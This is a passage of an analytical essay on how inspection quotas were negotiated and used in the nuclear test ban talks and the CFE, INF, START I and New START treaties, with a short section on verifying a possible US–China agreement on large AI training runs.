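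The host can also move equipment after it learns where the inspectors are going. If it had an even chance of clearing a violating site before they arrived, the detection probability in the 100-site state would fall from 56 to 33 percent. Short notice makes this harder, and satellites may spot the trucks. But Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, explain how an inspection can then make matters worse. If a satellite photographs an illegal missile and the host removes it before the team arrives, the inspectors will find nothing, and their government will find it harder to make an accusation that it might have made on the satellite evidence alone.

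Inspectors can improve their odds by using intelligence. In the 20-site state, suppose satellite images point to five suspicious sites, with a 60 percent chance that the violation is at one of them. Three inspections among those five have a 36 percent chance of finding it, more than double the 15 percent from a random choice. If the images are misleading and the violation is elsewhere, the chance is zero. OTA recalls that Britain first planned its search for German V-2 launch sites in France around railway lines, and only later learned that the rockets did not need them.

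A compromise is to inspect two suspicious sites and one of the others. This lowers the chance of detection to 27 percent, but any site could be inspected. OTA's ideal was to spread inspections so that a violation would have equal drawbacks for the other side at every site, including the consequences of being caught. Inspectors would then search likely places most often and unlikely ones occasionally.

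### How deterrence depends on the penalty

Inspections can deter cheating even if they never find a violation. In the simplest case, a state compares what it would gain from an undetected violation with what it would lose if caught. At a detection probability of 56 percent, cheating is not worthwhile if the loss is more than about 0.8 times the gain. At 15 percent, the loss has to be nearly six times the gain. A small quota can therefore be enough if the response to a violation would be severe and credible, but even a large quota may fail to deter cheating if the response would be weak.

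Lippitz and Strait add the risk of false accusation. In their model, x is the probability that the inspecting state responds to a real violation and y is the probability that it leaves a compliant state alone. Compliance pays when:

y × (value of accepted compliance) + (1 − y) × (value of a false accusation) > (1 − x) × (value of an undetected violation) + x × (value of a detected violation)

For example, let accepted compliance be worth 0, an undetected violation +1, and any accusation −1, whether true or false. If x is 56 percent, a violation is worth 0.44 − 0.56, or −0.12 on average, so a state that is never falsely accused does better by complying. But if a compliant state has a 20 percent chance of being falsely accused, compliance is worth −0.2 on average, and cheating is better. Inspections that clear up false suspicions can therefore strengthen deterrence even if they never find a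 violation.

Inspections also make cheating more expensive. A state that has to hide weapons from inspectors as well as satellites may need to spread out its production or build better hiding places. Lippitz and Strait suggest that these costs could lead it to build fewer illegal weapons, or none.

A government that relies on penalties to justify a small inspection quota is assuming that its treaty partner can be deterred. Penalties do not help against a partner that will cheat regardless. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a state that does not know whether its partner is a violator, a complier or "deterrable", and must decide how much evidence should count as a violation. Against a determined violator, only the chance of detection matters. If the partner would comply anyway, a low threshold for evidence causes false alarms without any benefit.

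## Negotiating the number

A detection formula shows what a given number of inspections is likely to find, but governments still have to agree on the number. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number for four years without settling it. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued mainly over what to count, and they reached agreement that year.

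### A quota in place of a veto

Because scientists could not always distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake using seismographs, the West wanted to send inspectors to the site. A US participant in the talks recalls in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that the United States would not accept any plan without such visits.

The first Western proposal, in December 1958, called for inspecting every unidentified event of five kilotons or more and a random fifth of the smaller ones, with no annual quota (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). By the estimates of the time, this meant 20 to 100 inspections a year worldwide. Within months, American scientists concluded from new test data that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than they had thought, which raised the estimate under the same rule to more than 1,500. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had demanded a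 veto over every inspection.

The idea of a quota came from the Soviet side. In early 1959 the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov told a British minister privately that Moscow would find inspections easier to accept if it knew how many to expect each year. He mentioned figures from about three to more than 20. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan took the idea to Moscow and then to Washington, where he compared the quota to a bisque in golf, a free stroke that a player may take at any point. In April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the principle. His negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, explained that under a quota the other side could demand an inspection of a suspicious event without a vote. The Soviet Union was offering to give up its veto over inspections in return for a limit on their number, but it wanted a "small number" and refused to set it as a percentage of events.

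Khrushchev argued that a few inspections would be enough, because the possibility of one would deter a violator. He also feared what inspectors would see. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote his later explanation that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". This fear had some basis, since President Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

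American officials disagreed over who should judge the quota idea. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, called the quota a technical question for experts, while the State Department considered it political. Jacobson and Stein think it was both. Scientists could estimate which explosions the network would detect, but they could not determine how much risk the country should accept.

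### From 20 to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which scientists equated with about 19 kilotons in soft volcanic rock. It asked to inspect a fifth of the events of that size that the network located. American scientists expected about 100 such events a year in the Soviet Union, which meant 20 inspections. The Soviet Union proposed three that July. It regarded the quota as a political compromise and did not tie it to any count of earthquakes.

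| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 a year | A quota, but no figure |
| July 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| May–June 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of events | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November–December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| July 1963 | Accepts a partial ban without inspections | None |

In May 1961 the United States offered a sliding scale under which it would have 12 inspections in a year with up to 60 located events, and one more for every five events above that, up to a maximum of 20 inspections.

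Most of the later reduction followed from better data. The old estimate of Soviet earthquakes relied on records from 1932 and 1936. In 1962 a US research programme called Vela cut the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40. At one inspection for every five earthquakes, the annual quota would fall from 20 to eight.

But the United States had also dropped the magnitude threshold and proposed to ban all underground tests. According to Vela, there were 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, which is equivalent to about two kilotons. Inspecting a fifth of them would have meant 34 inspections a year. The United States was therefore asking for fewer inspections while trying to ban more kinds of test.

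The reduction to seven came with a change in who would inspect. The other nuclear side, rather than an international staff, would supply the team's leader and more than half of its technical experts, and US officials argued that this would make each visit more effective. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would reportedly have settled for six, and the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought five was enough. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy would have considered either figure if the two sides agreed on how to carry out the inspections.

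A quota of three was harder to accept because a government would not want to use its last inspection early in the year. The US negotiator Arthur Dean told Soviet officials that two or three inspections would amount to one. If the United States always kept two in reserve, it would have one to use for most of the year under a quota of three and five under a quota of seven.

### The misunderstanding of 1962

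In the autumn of 1962, American officials tried to get the Soviet Union to accept inspection in principle again before discussing figures. On 30 October Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States had a small number in mind. At about the same time, Wiesner assured Fedorov that the United States could reduce its demand if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections.

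On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He wrote that Dean had said two to four would be enough. The offer delighted Kennedy, but he replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

By his own account in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) answered "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked whether two or three inspections would do, and in November he explained that "small" meant something closer to eight or ten. Dean wrote this after the dispute had begun, so he had reason to defend himself, but his aide confirmed the figures, according to the State Department's history of the talks, the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The *Summary* also notes that no interpreter was present, and that Dean recalled saying that only two of the eight to ten inspections had to be in areas with few earthquakes.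 That smaller number may have added to the confusion.

Wiesner's conversation is harder to reconstruct. Soviet delegates maintained that he had asked for two to three inspections. Jacobson and Stein believe he never meant to suggest so few, but note that American delegates in Geneva did not deny the Soviet account. This hurt the US case with the eight non-aligned countries at the talks, which had expected Washington to ask for five.

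The misunderstanding made the Soviet figure harder to change. By his own account, Khrushchev had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections by telling it that this would secure a treaty. When the Americans asked for more, he felt betrayed and thought he could not ask his colleagues for another concession. Mayhew and colleagues advise negotiators to use precise terms and keep accurate records, because a word can mean different things to each side. Here, one side took "small" to mean three inspections, while the other meant eight or more.

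### Did the number sink the comprehensive ban?

Mayhew and colleagues write that the two countries could not agree on a comprehensive ban because they disagreed over the number of inspections. The number was an obstacle, but the record suggests that a compromise on five would not have been enough to secure a ban.

The two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was. The United States proposed that a team could search up to 500 square kilometres for up to six weeks, and that the host could fly the team there in its own aircraft. Soviet delegates refused to discuss such details until the West accepted their number, while American delegates refused to settle on a number until they knew the details. Both positions were reasonable, since seven visits to places where the host could restrict access might be worth less than three thorough searches, but a host that agreed to the details first would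 have less to bargain with over the number. The two sides also disagreed about the number of automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, with the United States again wanting seven and the Soviet Union three.

No one could say how much more seven inspections would achieve than three. Suppose the Soviet Union carried out one secret test that looked just like its 40 larger earthquakes. If inspectors chose among the 41 events at random, they would have a 17 percent chance of visiting the test site with seven inspections and a 7 percent chance with three. Intelligence could have improved both figures. But the Vela scientists told Congress in March 1963 that they could not estimate how likely a team was to find proof once it arrived. If that chance was one in two, the overall chances of finding proof through random selection would be 9 and 4 percent. No quota would have helped with explosions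 too small for the seismographs to register, since inspectors would not have known where to go.

The US Senate might have rejected the treaty anyway. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark estimated that at most 57 senators would support the proposal for seven inspections, ten short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Wiesner later doubted that the Senate would have accepted a comprehensive ban with any number of inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing regardless of verification. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), domestic pressure to resume testing and competition for world opinion had affected the talks from the start, alongside the technical doubts.

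Khrushchev withdrew his offer on 15 July 1963, according to a telegram from the American envoy Averell Harriman quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspections. Jacobson and Stein doubt that the Soviet Union was ever entirely willing to accept inspectors, but they think American policy was never flexible enough to find out.

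### Who gains from the choice of unit

In the CFE talks, the sides had more in common. Houser (1990), in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study for the US Department of Energy, concluded that both alliances, and NATO especially, wanted the least intrusive inspections that would be adequate.

The alliances disagreed about how to divide the inspections among states. NATO wanted to base each state's quota on its territory and equipment, while the Warsaw Pact preferred to count units and sites. To see why this mattered, suppose two states must together accept 100 inspections a year. State A has five million square kilometres, 20,000 weapons and 900 units at 400 sites. State B has one million square kilometres, 10,000 weapons and 600 units, also at 400 sites.

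| Basis of the quota | State A accepts | State B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 83 | 17 |
| Territory and weapons, weighted equally | 75 | 25 |
| Weapons | 67 | 33 |
| Units | 60 | 40 |
| Sites | 50 | 50 |

State A, which is large and groups its units on shared bases, would do best if negotiators counted sites and worst if they counted territory. The Soviet Union was in a similar position, since it had by far the most land in the treaty area. Counting only equipment would have favoured neither alliance in the long run, because the treaty set equal ceilings for both. Koulik and Kokoski list the ceilings for each side as 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Adding territory to the formula would have shifted inspections towards the Soviet Union.

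Each basis also had a practical argument for it. A state cannot change its territory to reduce its quota, whereas the Soviet Union had cut its count of units by moving equipment east of the Urals. But inspectors check units and weapons, and a large empty region gives them little to inspect.

The negotiators settled on units, which suited the Soviet Union, and then had to choose a percentage. According to unconfirmed reports, Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, thought it sufficient to inspect 7 to 8 percent of units a year, and later offered 15, 10, 15 and 10 percent for the treaty's four periods. The treaty set 20, 10, 20 and 15 percent. If those reports are right, the Soviet Union accepted higher percentages than it had offered in three of the four periods. For a state with 910 units, this meant 136 inspections a year in the final period instead of 91.

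### From a violation to a number

The two cases suggest that negotiators should first agree which violation matters, then choose the unit to count, then the formula, and finally the number. The American position of 1960 followed this order. The violation was an underground test above magnitude 4.75, the unit was a seismic event of that size, the formula was one inspection for every five events, and the number was 20. When scientists found that there were fewer earthquakes than estimated, the United States could lower its number without changing the formula. The Soviet figure of three was not based on a formula, so new data gave Moscow no reason to change it.

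The CFE negotiators also left the percentage until late. They wanted to prevent a surprise attack, which would require large formations, so a regiment was a sensible unit to count. Once they had agreed on the unit, they could compare offers directly, because 10 percent and 15 percent were shares of the same list.

A formula leaves the host unsure how many inspections it will face. This was Fedorov's original complaint, and the sliding scale of 1961 partly addressed it. The number of inspections could rise with the number of earthquakes, but the Soviet Union would have known that it could never exceed 20.

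### Adequate verification as a political settlement

Daley, like Mayhew and colleagues, considers the choice of a standard for adequate verification political. Evidence about detection limits and false alarms only narrows the range of reasonable answers. In Daley's view, neither the American figure of seven nor the Soviet figure of three came from a technical expert. This description fits the Soviet figure better. The American one began with an estimate of the number of earthquakes, although the decision to inspect one event in five was also a judgement.

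Opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining uncertainty. In the test ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, and in 1963 US scientists thought it could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 200 or more. But its importance depended on whether a state could dig such a cavity and keep it secret. Opponents could assume this would be easy, while supporters could assume it would be difficult and risky.

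Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI, and considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. The two governments would first have to decide what size of undeclared run they needed to detect, and how reliably and how soon. They would also need a rule for runs split among several companies or countries, and would have to revisit the threshold as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

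Daley mainly worries that attempts to solve one problem will aggravate another. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. This leaves doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand a higher standard that requires more access. Better analysis may not help, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract commercial and military secrets from the same data.

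Better monitoring can also bring two sides closer to agreement. In the test ban talks, Vela's research allowed the United States to ask for fewer inspections. But a count of earthquakes revealed few Soviet secrets, while records of how a data center uses its chips could reveal much more, including how a company trains its models and how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power.

To slow this cycle, Daley proposes monitoring methods that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, and that let the host check what inspectors have collected. Experts whom both governments trust should also test the methods against agreed evasion scenarios before negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted, though Daley thinks AI will require much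 shorter cycles. This assumes that both governments want an agreement. A state that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept any inspections.

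## Quotas that fall over time under the INF Treaty

In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. In the INF Treaty of 1987 they agreed on 20, and on a schedule for reducing that number. Under Article XI, as printed in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years after the treaty took effect, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. The total was:

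(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 60 + 75 + 50 = 185 inspections

The treaty set these quotas "per calendar year", but it took effect on 1 June 1988, so its first three years spanned four calendar years. A literal reading might have allowed 80 inspections in that period instead of 60. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) shows that US inspectors avoided this problem by counting in treaty years, from June to May.

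Both sides had the same quota, although the Soviet Union had about 130 declared sites and the United States had 31. The table shows what share of each side's sites the other could visit in a year. The shares are approximate because a few sites were exempt.

| Treaty years | Inspections a year | Share of Soviet sites | Share of US sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1988 to May 1991 | 20 | 15% | 65% |
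| June 1991 to May 1996 | 15 | 12% | 48% |
| June 1996 to May 2001 | 10 | 8% | 32% |

Soviet inspectors could therefore see every US site in less than two years, while US inspectors needed more than six years to see every Soviet site. A percentage quota would have removed this difference, but equal numbers are easier to present at home as a fair bargain. The treaty also protected the allies that hosted missiles by barring each side from using more than half its annual quota in any one of these countries, so Soviet teams could make at most ten of their 20 inspections in West Germany in the first year.

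### Why the number could fall

In the first three years inspectors had to check figures that kept changing, because the two countries were moving 2,692 missiles by truck and train from bases to a few elimination sites and destroying them. If a country declared 30 missiles at a base, inspectors had to confirm that there were 30 and not 35. After May 1991 no site was allowed to have any, so a single missile or launcher would have proved a violation.

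A state that wanted its missiles back would also have had to build and test them. The treaty banned both, satellites could watch for test flights, and inspectors stood at the gate of the Soviet assembly plant at Votkinsk. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the US inspection agency, told a Latvian reporter that inspectors would probably return, "but infrequently", because the bases would be empty. Harahan records the remark in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official history.

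The lower quota reduced the chance of detecting a violation. If missiles had reappeared at one Soviet site in June 1996 and stayed there, inspectors making ten random visits a year would have had only a 33 percent chance of reaching that site before inspections ended. The falling quota was reasonable only because an old base was an unlikely place to hide missiles and because other kinds of monitoring continued. The CFE Treaty's quota, by contrast, rose again after the reductions, when armies still had thousands of permitted tanks for inspectors to count.

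The INF quotas also fell on fixed dates, regardless of how many missiles had been eliminated. The quota would have dropped to 15 in June 1991 even if half the missiles had remained. This did not matter because both sides finished on time, but negotiators who are less sure of the timetable could lower the quota only after each stage of elimination is complete.

### Inspections outside the quota

Most INF inspections did not count against the quota. The table gives the inspection agency's totals up to June 1994, leaving out continuous monitoring.

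| Type | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors | What determined the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 | Sites declared at the start |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 | The host's schedule for destroying missiles |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 | Sites the host closed |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 | The annual quota |
| Total | 459 | 275 | |

Baseline inspections took place between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. Closeout inspections confirmed that a site had no missiles, launchers or related activity left, and had to take place within 60 days of the scheduled closure. If a baseline team arrived after a site had closed, its visit also counted as the closeout inspection, and the inspecting side could not ask for a second one. The treaty required each side to send inspectors for the destruction of missiles at elimination sites, rather than only giving it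 the right to do so.

Up to 30 inspectors could live at the gates of the Votkinsk plant and of a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. This right also lasted 13 years, but both countries would have lost it sooner if, after the second year, neither had assembled missiles resembling the banned ones for 12 consecutive months. They would have regained it if such work resumed.

The quota covered less than a quarter of US inspections in the first six years, but the host could prepare least for these visits.

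### One inspection, step by step

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the inspection procedure. The United States had to give Moscow at least 16 hours' notice, so a team of ten inspectors announced at 8 a.m. could land at midnight. The notice named the point of entry, which was Moscow for the western Soviet Union and Ulan-Ude for the east, but not the site to be inspected. Soviet escorts met the team and examined its equipment.

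The team had to name the site it would inspect between four and 24 hours after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving that site, and nine hours to take the team there. A team starting from Moscow could choose any of 72 bases and facilities. Harahan explains that the distances forced both countries to keep aircraft available to transport teams.

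The team would arrive by 1 p.m. and receive a site diagram and a briefing on what was there. It could begin inspecting by 2 p.m. and continue for 24 hours, or up to 32 if both team leaders agreed, though they never extended a visit in the first three years. Inspectors could post people at the exits to check departing vehicles, and could look inside any building or container large enough to hold a banned item. They carried tape measures, scales and two Polaroid cameras. Only the escorts could take the photographs, and both sides kept a print.

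After an inspection, the team had four hours to finish its report. Inspectors recorded anything they could not explain, but governments decided whether it was a violation and could raise the matter in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that dealt with disputes. Each side could conduct only one short-notice inspection at a time, although the same team could go on to another site.

The hosts in this example knew 29 hours ahead that a team would visit a site, but learned which site only nine hours ahead. They had to freeze movements there for the last eight hours. The freeze depended on the hosts' compliance, but a convoy leaving the base during those hours would have been easy to see in satellite images.

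### Why closed sites stayed eligible

After a site closed and left the list of active bases, the other side could still use its quota to return to it. Both countries had to close all their INF sites by the end of May 1991, and 125 of the 185 permitted inspections came after that date. Without the right to return, inspectors would have had no sites to visit in those later years, and a host could have removed a troublesome base from inspection by declaring it closed.

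The strongest practical reason was that the Soviet Union converted some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. The treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and their second stages differed in length by only a few centimetres. US negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

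The two sides dealt with this by measuring radiation. In the summer of 1989 a US team recorded the neutrons coming from both kinds of missile in their canisters, as a standard for comparison. At a converted base, inspectors measured the canisters from outside. If a reading differed from the standard by more than 50 percent, the hosts had to open that canister. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened. They could therefore check a whole base of permitted missiles while seeing only one of them directly.

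Short-notice teams could not visit missile production plants, even former ones, or certain launch sites for research rockets. The treaty also gave them no right to visit undeclared sites, so Richter's description of these inspections as "anytime, anywhere" is accurate only for declared sites.

### How much of the quota each side used

Both countries used all 60 of their inspections in the first three years, according to Harahan. By June 1994 each side had made 105, the maximum for six years (60 plus three times 15). Since the treaty had no provision for carrying unused inspections forward, each side must have made 20 in each of the first three years and 15 in each of the next three.

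The Soviet Union broke up in the middle of this period, but Willford (1997) reports in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* that inspections continued without interruption. The United States regarded 12 successor states as bound by the treaty. Six of them had INF sites, but Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, did not take part in inspections. The other four, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, agreed to divide the inspections of US sites among themselves. Minsk, Kiev and Almaty became new points of entry for US teams.

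Judging by the figure of 105, the four states shared one quota instead of receiving one each. The United States likewise had to spread a single quota over four countries, which kept the original balance between the two sides. Under the CFE Treaty, by contrast, each successor state had its own quota.

For the last seven years only totals are available. In a speech published as *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (International Information Programs, 2001), Ambassador Steven Steiner said that the United States had made 540 inspections in 13 years and the other parties 311. Subtracting the totals as of June 1994 leaves 81 US inspections and 36 by the others. Missile destruction and site closures were finished by then, so nearly all of these were probably short-notice inspections, of which each side had 80 left. On this estimate, the United States used all of its remaining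 quota and the successor states less than half of theirs.

The estimate for the successor states is less certain because official totals conflict. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) credits the United States with 851 inspections and the other side with 540, apparently because someone mistook the joint total (540 plus 311) for the US figure. A Russian general quoted in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) gave 770 for the United States and 440 for Russia. Still, it would make sense for Russia to have used less of its quota, because it had less reason to keep inspecting. Many Soviet sites had become bases for other missiles, while in Germany, where both countries had kept missiles, 11 of the 12 former INF sites passed into civilian use.

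### The end of inspection rights

The ban on missiles had no time limit, but the right to inspect ended at midnight on 31 May 2001. The parties could still use satellites and other intelligence, and monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. They could also call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, but it could not order an inspection.

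US intelligence believes that Russia began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly alleged a violation in 2014. Russia denied the allegation. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute.

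By then any inspection needed Russia's consent, and the two governments disagreed about what an adequate one would be. In Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. The US negotiator, Andrea Thompson, said that Moscow would not allow a proper inspection (The Moscow Times, 2019). A week later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. US and NATO officials stayed away, and the treaty ended that August.

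### Would a longer quota have helped?

If the two countries had kept ten inspections a year for as long as the ban lasted, still limited to the old INF sites, the United States would probably have had at least one useful site to inspect. According to press reports, one 9M729 unit remained at the Kapustin Yar test site, where the Soviet Union had destroyed many of its SS-20s. The United States knew where Russia had tested the missile, so it would not have had to choose sites at random.

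A visit could have helped establish that the missile existed. Russia did not acknowledge it until the United States published its name in late 2017, more than three years after the first public accusation. With a quota, US inspectors could also have visited Kapustin Yar routinely, without first accusing Russia or revealing their intelligence.

But the other known unit had moved to a different base, and Russia didn't have to use a base from the 1988 list. Even at Kapustin Yar, inspectors would have had to stay within the boundaries declared for the old site, and the exemption for research launch sites might have kept them away from some launchers. A fixed list helps inspectors check that old bases stay closed, but it is less useful once a state can put a new missile somewhere else.

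The dispute was also about range, which inspectors could not measure during a 24-hour visit. The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and defined range as the distance a missile could cover before its fuel ran out. US officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Russia maintained that the missile could not reach 500 kilometres, and that it was longer than an older model because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. Under the old procedures, inspectors could have measured the canister from outside but could not have checked how much fuel the missile carried.

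If the quota had lasted longer, the United States would therefore have had a better chance of settling whether the missile existed, but little chance of settling how far it could fly. To settle the dispute over range, the parties would have needed access to sites not on the 1988 list, flight-test data, and an agreement before any visit on what evidence would be decisive.

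## Fixed numbers by type of site under START I and New START

START I and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, gave both sides equal numbers of inspections, as the INF Treaty had. The numbers did not change from year to year, and each side had to use its inspections for particular tasks or kinds of site.

Under START I, each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year. Fifteen were for checking updated data at declared facilities or visiting a listed suspect site, ten for counting the warheads on a missile, and three for returning to facilities that the host had taken off its list. These 28 covered four of the treaty's nine types of inspection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). The other five, including visits to confirm that the host had destroyed or converted weapons, had no annual quota.

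New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A missile counted as deployed when it was in or on its launcher. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, of two types. Ten were Type One, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight were Type Two, mostly at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as depots and repair plants. Neither side could use a spare Type Two inspection to count the warheads on a missile.

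### Type One inspections

The protocol required at least 32 hours' notice of the team's arrival. According to the official US commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the team named the site within four hours of landing, and the host then had one hour to halt movements there. The host had 24 hours to take the team to the site, compared with nine under the INF Treaty. The longer limit allowed for bad weather and reduced the number of teams that arrived late.

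At a missile base, the escorts first gave the inspectors a written count of the warheads on each deployed missile. The team leader then chose one missile, and the inspectors counted its warheads. The host therefore had to commit to a count for each missile before it knew which one the team would check. It could cover each warhead to hide the design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the host said an object on the missile was non-nuclear, the inspectors could test it with radiation detectors.

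The team could also choose one launcher that the host had declared empty. If it held a missile, the inspectors could count that missile's warheads too. They also checked the serial numbers of stored missiles against the treaty's database. At an air base, they could examine up to three bombers.

Several rules stopped a host from wasting the other side's quota. Many missiles and bombers spend time away from base, so the escorts had to report how many were present. If fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were there, the team could choose another site or go home without using up an inspection. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine missiles and 70 percent for bombers. For example, if 25 of a base's 40 mobile missiles were out on patrol, only 38 percent were present, so the team could leave and keep its inspection. Inspections cancelled because of late transport or an emergency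 did not count against the quota either.

Another rule let each side make a second Type One inspection in the same year at no more than two bases, so using all ten inspections meant visiting at least eight bases.

### Type Two inspections and the other claims on the quota

In a routine Type Two inspection, the team had 24 hours to check the number and type of non-deployed missiles and launchers at a depot, loading or repair facility, test range or training site. It could also confirm that a closed facility had stayed closed. Inspectors could visit the same facility at most twice a year.

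The eight Type Two inspections also had to cover destroyed and converted weapons. If Russia cut up missiles or filled in silos, or the United States altered submarine launch tubes so they could no longer fire ballistic missiles, a visit to confirm the work counted as one of the eight. This left the inspecting side worse off than under START I.

The negotiators partly made up for this by having each inspection cover more. A state destroying solid-fuelled missiles had to let the remains accumulate twice a year, each time to about a quarter of that year's total, and then notify the other side. Two inspections could therefore cover about half of the missiles destroyed that year. The same rule applied to mobile launchers. A side that inspected both accumulations of missiles at one plant and both accumulations of launchers at another would have had four Type Two inspections left for everything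 else.

Some activities did not count against the inspection quotas. These included exhibitions, at which a state showed the other side a new type of missile or the first example of a conversion. Russia also wanted to check four US submarines that had been built for ballistic missiles and now carried cruise missiles. It could do so only during a Type One inspection of the base where the submarine was docked, up to six times over the life of the treaty and no more than twice for any one submarine. These checks used no extra inspections, but the team could not also look at an empty launcher during the same visit.

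### Did 18 inspections equal 28?

When the US Senate debated New START in 2010, the treaty's supporters had to explain why the number of inspections had fallen by more than a third. They answered that a Type One inspection combined two START I inspections, one to check data and one to count warheads. Counting each of the ten Type One inspections twice and adding the eight Type Two inspections gives 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) calls the two treaties' totals "actually equivalent", and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes them as "essentially equivalent".

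The other half of the argument was that inspectors had fewer sites to visit. START I had covered about 70 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, while New START covered 35, all in Russia. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that New START provided "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year".

| | START I | New START, counting each visit once | New START, counting Type One visits twice |
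|---|---|---|---|
| US inspections a year | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| Sites | About 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Inspections per site | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Mullen's statement is right only if each Type One inspection counts as two. Actual visits per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51, or a little under 30 percent.

Whether to count New START's combined inspections twice depends on what the inspections are for. A team that checks a base's data and counts a missile's warheads in one trip gathers about as much information as two START I teams would have, but it surprises the host only once. Two separate START I inspections could have gone to two bases, or to the same base in March and again in October. Deterrence depends on how often a host might have to open a site at short notice, so 18, which counts each combined inspection once, is the more relevant figure for that purpose.

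The comparison also includes the effect of site closures, which New START did not cause. Russia and its neighbours had closed half of the sites by 2010. If START I had stayed in force, its 28 inspections would have been spread over the same 35 sites, or 0.80 visits per site. Compared with that rate, New START cut visits per site by 36 percent.

The figure of 28 also excludes the START I inspections that had no quota. Senator Richard Lugar, a supporter of New START, cited 600 START inspections over the treaty's 15 years, an average of 40 a year. If US inspectors had used four of their 18 New START inspections to confirm eliminations, they would have had 14 left for routine visits to 35 sites, or 0.40 per site, the same as under START I.

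Each New START inspection revealed more than one under START I, however. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more than that number. In July 2009 this rule produced an official count of more than 5,900 deployed US warheads, while the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200. Under New START, inspectors checked the actual number of warheads on a particular missile. The parties also had to give serial numbers for all their missiles and heavy bombers, whereas START I had required them only for mobile missiles. An unexpected serial number at a depot would have been evidence of a hidden missile, even if the total there was correct.

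The supporters' claim is therefore fair about how much data the inspections could gather, but it overstates how often Russia would have to admit inspectors.

### Were ten warhead checks enough?

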